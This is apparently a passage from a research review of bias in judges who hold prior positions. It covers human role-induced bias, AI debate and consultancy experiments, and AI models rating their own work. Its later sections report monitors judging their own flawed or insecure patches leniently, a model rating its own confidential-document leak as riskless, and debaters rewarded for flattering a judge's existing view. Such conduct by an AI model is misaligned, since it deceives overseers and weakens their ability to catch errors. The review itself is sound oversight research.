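People who hold different beliefs may also know different things, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of being on a side. Assigning the sides at random solves this problem. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, did so with a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the procedure:

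1. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and knew that they had the same material.
2. Each predicted how much a judge who had read it had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the answer, which was $30,560.
3. They had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement, with legal fees rising every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award applied.

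Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the testimony, and others only after they had made their predictions. The pairs who knew their sides first settled less often, as we would expect if taking a side changes how people read evidence.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements again fell when people knew their side before reading the evidence, but by much less, and a Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success. In their data, the whole fall in settlements was explained by people giving more weight to legal arguments for their own side. Reading the evidence before taking a side probably helps, but the benefit may be small.

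When two sides know their roles from the start, their predictions of the award can differ widely. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with the same lawsuit. Plaintiffs in the 26 ordinary pairs predicted an award $21,783 higher on average than defendants did, a gap equal to about 70% of what the judge actually awarded. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes such gaps to selective evaluation of the evidence.

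Unlike the plaintiffs and defendants, an advocate may have no stake in the outcome beyond doing the job. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested advocates in a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. He randomly assigned 391 law students to act as counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant, or a justice. Most of the hearings lasted ten minutes, and afterwards the students predicted who would win. Half of the government's counsel predicted a government win, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of the defendant's counsel.

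The justices in this experiment are the closest equivalent to a fresh judge. Their predictions fell between those of the two sides, and Spamann could not distinguish them statistically from the midpoint. The experiment cannot show which of the three groups was closest to the truth, but at least one side must have been biased, because the sides were assigned at random. Spamann points out that the 30-point gap would arise even if 70% of the advocates were unbiased.

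People who have argued for one side can stay biased towards it after their role ends. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, gave 149 students in Germany a theft case with six pieces of evidence for guilt and six against. Each student acted as an intern for the prosecution or the defence and spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for that side. The role then ended, and the students could earn €5 by correctly predicting how a panel of real judges had decided. Former prosecution interns still predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than former defence interns, and on average thought the defendant 16 points more likely to be guilty.

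Engel and Glöckner also measured how the students' view of each piece of evidence changed. Before seeing the case, the students rated similar evidence in everyday stories, such as how far a confident witness proves that a particular person brought a colleague flowers. They rated it again after working on the case. Their ratings had shifted in favour of their assigned side, mainly because they gave less weight to the evidence against it.

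A party who gathers the evidence can also mislead neutral observers. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which students questioned suspects about a staged theft. Some students expected 80% of suspects to be guilty and others expected 20%. Observers who later heard recordings of the interviews judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. The difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). If the effect is real, a neutral doctor called in to settle a dispute between a clinician and an AI could repeat the clinician's error by relying on her notes.

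### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a completion date, an overseer can concede by degrees. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how people combine advice with their own estimates. The standard measure in this research is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer expects a repair to take 60 hours, an AI predicts 100, and she settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.25, so she has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's prediction. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

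Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people usually gave more weight to their own estimates than to an adviser's. They called this egocentric discounting and suggested that it happens because people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. If so, even someone who does not care about being right would discount advice.

How much discounting costs depends on how good the adviser is. Assume that the engineer and the AI make independent errors that average zero. The best weight for her to give the AI is then

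s² / (s² + a²),

where s is the typical size of her errors and a that of the AI's. This comes to 0.5 if they are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the AI's errors are typically half as large as hers. The table gives the average squared error of her final estimate, as a share of what it would be if she ignored the AI:

| Weight of advice | AI as accurate as she is | AI's typical error half of hers |
|---|---|---|
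| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 25% |

With an AI as accurate as she is, giving its figure a weight of 0.25 achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement, so she loses little by discounting it. With the more accurate AI, the same weight achieves only about half, and she would do much better to adopt the AI's figure outright.

The measure becomes unstable when the advice is very close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then almost zero. An average of 0.25 can also result from most people ignoring the advice and the rest adopting it in full. A low weight is evidence of bias only if the person had no good reason to think herself more accurate than the adviser.

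### Motive or prior belief

Researchers disagree about whether experiments like that of Lord and colleagues show motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that many designs cannot separate what people want to be true from what they already believe, because a person's politics predicts both. Randomly giving people congenial or uncongenial information does not solve the problem, because the congenial information usually fits their prior beliefs better.

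Suppose, for example, that half of all studies on deterrence are sound, that a sound study is right 80% of the time, and that a flawed one is right 50% of the time. A new study finds no deterrence. Someone who was 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder should put the chance that the study is sound at 34%. Someone who thought deterrence only 10% likely should put it at 60%. They disagree about the study's quality even though both have reasoned correctly and neither wants a particular answer.

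Both people should still move in the same direction, with the first person's belief in deterrence falling from 90% to 83% and the second's from 10% to 6%. Guess and Coppock found much the same pattern, in which ratings differed by side but beliefs moved together. The ratings that made the 1979 experiment famous therefore cannot establish bias by themselves. Establishing bias would require showing that the ratings differed by more than participants' prior beliefs justify, or that participants counted those beliefs twice, as in Rabin and Schrag's model.

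This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the experiments that assigned sides at random, because the two groups began with the same beliefs on average. These experiments are therefore better evidence that being on a side distorts judgement. They do not show that the distortion depends on wanting one's side to win while judging, since Engel and Glöckner's students had left their roles and could earn money only by being accurate. Engel and Glöckner attribute the result to coherence, meaning that as people settle on one account of a case, they unknowingly adjust the weight they give each piece of evidence until it fits. Wanting to win may still start this process. Engel and Glöckner cite work by Simon and colleagues in which participants who wanted more strongly for their side to win showed more bias.

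Removing an overseer's stake just before she rules may therefore be too late. If she has already spent an hour building a case for her diagnosis, she may read the test results differently, and a reward for accuracy will not necessarily undo that. This evidence is limited because most participants were predicting someone else's decision, and few had the authority to rule on the dispute themselves.

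### What weakens the effect

Warnings did little to reduce the bias in these experiments. Spamann reminded some of his students, just before they predicted the outcome, that they should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides' predictions was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Babcock and colleagues had earlier found that telling disputants about the bias had no effect on their predictions or on settlements. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

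Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case worked better. In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues had 23 pairs do this before making their predictions. The average gap between the plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the share of pairs who settled rose from 65% to 96%. The experiment was small, and two people can agree on a wrong figure. But the result fits earlier research, which Babcock and colleagues review, in which people who had to consider the opposite conclusion stopped favouring evidence that supported their own view.

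Waiting may help too. Engel and Glöckner note that in earlier experiments, people's distorted view of the evidence returned to normal after some time. Spamann's results do not show whether this happens with assigned roles. Students who had known their role for five days were about as biased as those who had learned it within the hour, but both groups had argued the case immediately before making their predictions.

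Another approach is to change how the judge hears the evidence. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) gave some participants an initial expectation about how a case should come out. Participants then heard the evidence from either two opposing advocates or one neutral presenter, and those who heard two advocates were less influenced by their expectation. This result is encouraging for methods such as AI debate, in which each side has a reason to present what the other leaves out. However, the experimenters had only just created the expectation, so it was probably easier to overcome than a professional's own conclusion.

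Professional training might also protect people from favoring their own side. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan et al., 2016) tested this by giving problems of statutory interpretation to 253 judges, as well as lawyers, law students and members of the public. One problem asked whether people who had left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. In some versions they were helping illegal immigrants, and in others they were building a border fence. Members of the public tended to divide according to their cultural and political outlook. Judges mostly agreed with each other whatever their outlook, and so did lawyers.

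The same judges were as divided as the public over the risks of climate change and legalising marijuana. Their training seemed to protect them only when they were using it. But the judges had no earlier ruling of their own to defend, so we cannot tell from their agreement how well they would have judged a challenge to one. Spamann's students, who were still in training, became biased after spending a few minutes arguing one side of a purely legal question.

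## Experiments in which human judges with prior beliefs oversee AI debates

In the older experiments, people mostly weighed evidence that researchers had written for them. In more recent studies, AI systems argued a case to people who already held a view. The researchers recorded each person's answer before the AI argued, so they could count how often people kept a wrong answer and how often they gave up a right one.

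### How the sessions run

Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 that could be checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. A debate session took about 11 minutes:

1. The judge read a claim, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. One copy of the model GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. The judge could then question either of them or point out problems.
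3. After three such rounds, the judge marked the claim true or false again, gave a new confidence rating and explained the decision in writing.

A consultancy session followed the same steps, but with a single copy of the model arguing for one side. In both kinds of session, the AI could quote from a set of sound and misleading web pages, which the judges could not consult themselves.

The experimenters chose the consultant's side at random, so it was right only about half the time. In the odds formula given earlier, this means a = 0.5, so the factor (1 − a)/a equals 1. A judge who knew how the side had been chosen should therefore change her odds only in response to the consultant's arguments, not because it disagreed with her. Real AI advice is usually right more often than this, so deferring to it leads to fewer mistakes than deferring to a consultant.

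### Judges who gave way too easily

Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions from their 68 judges. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The judges' general outlook had little to do with where they started. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work, but the claims were much narrower than that. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%. The prior position that a judge had to defend was therefore her answer to the particular claim. The consultancy sessions can be sorted by whether that answer was right and whether the consultant supported it:

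| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed with her | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Agreed with her | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Opposed her, correctly | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Opposed her, mistakenly | 140 | 49.3% |

When a consultant correctly opposed them, judges kept their wrong belief in 25% of sessions. When it opposed them mistakenly, they abandoned their correct belief in 51%. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but these figures suggest that giving way too easily was the bigger problem. Judges gave way in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant opposed them. If they had ignored every objection, they would have been right in 62.8% of those sessions instead of 58.7%.

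They accepted 75% of the correct challenges and 51% of the mistaken ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an overseer with the same rates would make about 894 correct rulings, slightly fewer than one who accepts everything the AI says.

Mainstream judges abandoned 61% of their correct answers when a consultant wrongly challenged them, compared with 39% for sceptics. When the challenge was correct, the two groups accepted it at similar rates (78% for mainstream judges and 72% for sceptics). Consultancy therefore lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%. Sceptics did slightly better with debate than with consultancy, but the difference could be due to chance.

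The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first. The experimenters then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had already practised the task, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Before hearing any argument, they were about as accurate as the full group, which suggests that they did not know more about COVID-19. But careful people may still benefit more from a debate.

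### A second test with separate groups

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by using different people in each condition. They recruited about 690 people online, of whom 507 remained after exclusions, and asked them about ten scientific and technical developments that few laypeople follow closely, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each person first chose between two general statements, one true and one false, such as that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. About half the people in each condition held the false belief.

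Each person then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. In one pair, about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the false statement, and two-thirds of people chose specific answers in line with their general belief. Everyone then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

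Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy moved it from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet raised people's average confidence rating from 57 to 73. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points, which could easily be chance with groups of 92 and 80 people. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve.

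The two studies can be compared more closely by working back from their published percentages to the number of judges who changed their minds in each direction:

| Study and method | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
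| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

In both studies, debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping more of their right answers. Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers in either one. The second advocate mainly protected judges from being talked out of correct views, whereas the 1972 experiment on adversarial presentation had given some reason to hope that hearing two advocates would make judges less attached to their own views.

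The format of the sessions may explain this. A judge who starts out right and meets a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has only her own knowledge to counter its arguments, whereas in a debate another AI argues her side. A judge who starts out wrong always hears the correct case in a debate, but she also hears a rebuttal. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, such a judge heard the correct case only 48% of the time, but when she did, it went unrebutted and usually persuaded her. For these judges, the rebuttal in a debate roughly cancelled out the benefit of always hearing the correct case.

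Firmly held errors were the hardest to correct. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate corrected 33% of judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, and consultancy corrected 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of people with a false general belief from 20% to 44%, so most of them still gave the wrong specific answer.

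Debates may change what people believe about a topic as a whole, and not only about the question debated, but the evidence for this is weak. Carro and colleagues gave another group a debate on one question and then asked them a different question about the same topic. In this group, 58.4% answered correctly, which was almost the same share as in the main debate group but not significantly better than guessing.

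### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. They sorted existing participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

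Weighting the votes added little. Both methods gained 19.4 points, and their final results differed by two of the 72 groups. Voting itself seems more useful, since the individual judges in these groups gained only about 13 points from the debates. But a vote cannot remove an error that most of the group shares, as the earlier arithmetic on majorities showed. With weighted voting, groups in which most people held the true general belief finished at 86%, while groups in which most held the false one finished at 44%, up from 19%.

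Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, small groups of judges talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. The debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, while average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. In another condition, each judge discussed the question with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

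More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct. Among people who had read a debate, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. An organisation could act on confident rulings and refer the rest to someone else, but only 28% of answers met that threshold, so it would have to refer most of them.

### AI systems as judges

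If people are too slow or too costly to judge every debate, a weaker AI could do it. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a prior belief by writing it into their instructions, and then had them judge the same debates. The table shows how often each model chose the correct specific statement before and after the debate:

| AI judge | Instructed to hold the true belief | Instructed to hold the false belief |
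|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief they had been given. Averaged over true and false beliefs, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points. Even these two remained wrong in at least 73% of cases when they started with a false belief.

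Models with no assigned belief usually answered correctly before the debate, and debate did not reliably improve their accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The order of the arguments strongly affected the smallest models. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 83% of debates when the correct side argued first and in 42% when it argued second.

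Panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority yielded 54% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Only panels that mixed models and personas became more accurate through discussion, improving from 58% to 64% with seven judges.

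Rahman and colleagues had found a more encouraging result. They gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and the model judges were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may have differed in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew. Carro and colleagues told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may therefore have been following the first instruction, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for a person who actually holds the belief. All of these model judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

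### When the prior belief is trust in the AI

An overseer can also start with no view of the question but a firm view of the AI. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation by letting GPT-4 give its own best answer instead of assigning it a side. Their 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but the experimenters told participants only that it was right most of the time.

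Participants gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of six points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, but their confidence rose more when it was right, so they had learned something. They finished with 74% of questions correct without GPT-4's list of suggestions and 73% with it, no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answer every time. The lists may have been too poor to help. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

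The rise in confidence is evidence of bias, though not proof. If people read evidence correctly and know how far to trust their sources, more evidence should on average lower their confidence in a false answer. An average rise suggests that they misread some of what they found, much as the biased observer does in Rabin and Schrag's model. But websites may mislead people too on the questions that misled GPT-4. Participants also often treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. That is reasonable for someone who would recognise a contradiction, but these were laypeople reading about surgery and evidence law, and they may have missed one. One participant explained, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

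Ten other people answered the same questions with online research but no AI, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in that group, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people this could be luck, but we would expect the same pattern if seeing the AI's answer pulls both good and bad researchers towards the AI's accuracy.

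In a smaller experiment, 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 about four questions each, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who had read both arguments moved less towards the AI's own answer. Their average shift would have taken someone from 50% to 74% confidence in that answer, compared with 83% for the others. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and neither did better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

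Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that questioning the model closely had helped. In the transcripts for one of the two tests, a set of factual questions, people who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. People who asked the model nothing did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people simply answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not.

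That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, so it would stop helping as models improve. The transcripts do not prove that people used it, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy also does not explain why the length of the conversation made no difference in the other test, which used long stories that nobody had time to read in full.

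The paper changed between its first version in 2025 and its publication in March 2026. The earlier abstract mentioned that showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. The published abstract omits this result and adds a caution that the failures of these simple methods are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Recchia and colleagues also moved the re-examination of the 2022 study from an appendix to the main text, reduced the smaller experiment to preliminary work, and left out the ten people who had worked without AI. The main findings did not change. The benefit of hearing both sides is promising and fits the debate experiments, but it still needs to be tested directly.

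Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten this kind of consultancy, where a leading model gives a human judge its own best answer. Rahman and colleagues' figures illustrate why this is harder to beat than a consultant who argues for a random side. If their consultant had been right 90% of the time, and the judges had responded to arguments for right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the judges would have been right in about 79% of sessions, compared with 70% with debate. They would still have done worse than someone who always accepted the consultant's answer.

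### How closely these judges resemble overseers

The participants in all these studies were online workers with little at stake. Carro and colleagues paid theirs roughly £10 to £20 an hour. Recchia and colleagues offered some of theirs a further $15 for most correct answers, which was a substantial sum over 48 questions. Those participants also became more confident in wrong answers after doing research. Being paid for accuracy is also different from the blame or embarrassment that a working overseer may face.

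The judges were also defending only beliefs, often weak ones, as in most research on AI advice. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, they rated their confidence in their first answers at 58 out of 100 on average. If professionals hold to their decisions more firmly, these experiments overstate how readily working overseers give up right answers and understate how often they keep wrong ones. Experts also know more about their subject than these judges did, which should help them recognise a bad objection.

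### What a judge's views teach the AI to argue

If developers train an AI on a judge's rulings, the judge's prior position can affect what the AI later argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how models behave when they know what a judge thinks, using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion on which four models gave consistent answers. Before each debate or consultancy, they described to the model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its usual answer, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would favour, but did so much less often when the description left out the judge's outlook.

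The description was fictional, and the actual judge was another AI instructed to be objective. Models were more persuasive to this judge when they defended their usual answer. The judge's choice depended little on which model was arguing, since it picked the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials. The questions had no correct answers and nobody trained the models on the results, so the experiment shows only that models will adapt their position to a judge when arguing to persuade it.

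Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions suggest what training would reward. When a judge's first answer was wrong, consultants who endorsed it won her final vote in 81% of sessions, and those who corrected it won in 75%. The difference could be chance, but even equal rates would give an AI no reason to correct her. When her first answer was right, consultants who agreed with it won 90% of the time, and those who opposed it won 51%. An AI that could choose its side and was rewarded only for winning would do best to find out what the judge believed and argue for that. Style can also earn rewards. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative presentation shifted human debate judges towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

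When debaters are assigned sides, they can't choose which position to defend. The correct side won 70% of such debates in Rahman and colleagues' study, so overall the format rewards arguing for the truth. But when the judge started out wrong, the false side won 55% of the time in that study and 65% in a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. On questions where the judge starts out wrong, training debaters on the judge's rulings would reward defending the mistake more often than correcting it.

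Developers could try to limit the problem by hiding the judge's views from the debaters, but this made little difference in the one direct test. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges with human beliefs were right after 77.3% of debates when the debaters knew nothing about them, and after 78.5% when the debaters had a full description. However, those debaters had not been trained to persuade a particular judge. A debater trained for many rounds against the same judges could learn their views from the rulings alone.

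## Experiments in which AI systems judge their own answers

An AI model that judges its own answers can keep a wrong answer or give up a right one, just as a person can, even though it has no reputation to protect and no employer to answer to. In the debates described above, researchers assigned the AI judges their starting beliefs, but developers also ask models to judge their own work, which makes each model a party through authorship. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, review their own changes before submitting them, and some safety systems use a model to check whether the action it has just proposed is dangerous.

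### Hiding the first answer

To measure how a prior position affects a judge, a researcher would ideally record the position and then erase the judge's memory of it. This is impossible with people. Trouche and colleagues came close by presenting participants' own arguments as someone else's, but about half of the participants noticed. In a simple test, however, a language model's only record of the conversation is the text it receives, so researchers can delete its answer from that text and ask the question again without the model seeing its earlier answer.

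Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, built an experiment on this:

1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each.
2. They presented the question again, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx".
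3. They added advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was blank.
4. The model gave its final answer.

The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could pair any advice with any question. They tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer an average of 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

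To check whether Gemma was just copying whatever answer it saw, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question.

The researchers also tested whether seeing the first answer affected how often Gemma changed it only when the answer was Gemma's own. They told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed it about equally often whether it was hidden (31.3%) or visible (33.2%). Seeing the answer should have mattered more when it came from another model, because that is at least a second opinion, whereas Gemma's own earlier answer should have given it no new information.

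### Giving way too easily

The same models also gave too much weight to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By the odds formula given earlier, the odds that the model is right become 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. The model should lose 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A shift that large would take the model in the example down to 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

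When an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, disagreed with Gemma's hidden answer, Gemma usually switched unless it had been at least 77% confident. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 70%, Gemma had to be about 96% confident before it would usually keep its answer, although 70% should have been enough.

These models give advice too much weight, unlike people in the advice experiments described earlier, who usually gave it too little. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each model's confidence in its first answer differed from the Bayesian standard after opposing advice. A positive number means the model was too confident.

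| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −31 | −25 |

The two Gemma models tended to keep an answer they could see, which largely offset their overreaction to criticism. When the answer was hidden, this tendency disappeared and they changed their answers too readily. GPT-4o changed its answer in 83.8% of trials even when the answer was visible, and changing too readily was its main problem in both conditions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, also changed its answer less often when it was visible (18.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it was hidden), but the researchers had no access to its probabilities.

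Because the advice was invented, these figures measure departures from ideal reasoning and cannot be used to estimate how often a model would wrongly keep or wrongly give up its answer with a real adviser. The questions were also simple and factual, unlike a dispute over a long piece of work.

### Rating one's own code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to real oversight. Models wrote patches, which are changes to a program meant to fix a reported fault, and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Software tests established whether it actually worked. The model rated the same patch in three settings:

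- in a fresh conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message;
- in a later message of the conversation in which the model had written it;
- in the same reply as the patch itself.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ratings 0.5. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own earlier message, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply.

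The score fell from 0.99 because self-rating raised the ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones. If the model had added a point to everything it had written, the order and therefore the score would not have changed. An overseer that inflates its ratings unevenly like this is most lenient toward its own work when that work is faulty. The paper attributes these scores to GPT-5 in a figure caption but to Claude Sonnet 4 in the text.

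The score stayed at 0.99 in every setting when the model rating the patches had not written them. Developers usually test an AI monitor on a fixed set of examples, often written by people or other models. Such a test would not have revealed the problem, and the monitor would have done worse in use than its developers expected.

The bias also affected judgements of safety. In one test, planted comments in a program led models to write patches with security flaws, and a model could be five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared in the model's own message. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

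The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model who had written the patch also made little difference. In a fresh conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. In the Gemma experiment, attributing the answer to another model did remove the bias. The results may differ because the Gemma model would otherwise have treated the answer as its own, whereas the patch appeared in someone else's message. Perhaps a model treats whatever is in its own messages as its own unless told otherwise, and simply telling it that it wrote something is too weak to produce the same effect.

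*Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether the company's models rated a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 did so by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 test of coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, found that they did not rate their own company's code more favourably. Both results are reassuring about open favouritism, but the Anthropic test relied on stated authorship, which also had little effect in the patch experiment, so a model could pass it and still be lenient towards work in its own earlier messages.

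Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Not every model showed the bias in every task, and it was weakest when the researchers inserted text that the model had not written. In a test that used essays inserted this way, only three of the ten models judged the essays less harmful when they were presented as the model's own work, and the other seven judged them more harshly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related effect in six models with downloadable weights, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

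In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with 284 well-educated people on similar evaluation tasks. The agents rated options more favourably after choosing them, and more so when they appeared to control the choice. Some agents still evaluated the options better than the people did, so a biased AI judge may be better than the human it replaces.

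### Preferring one's own answers

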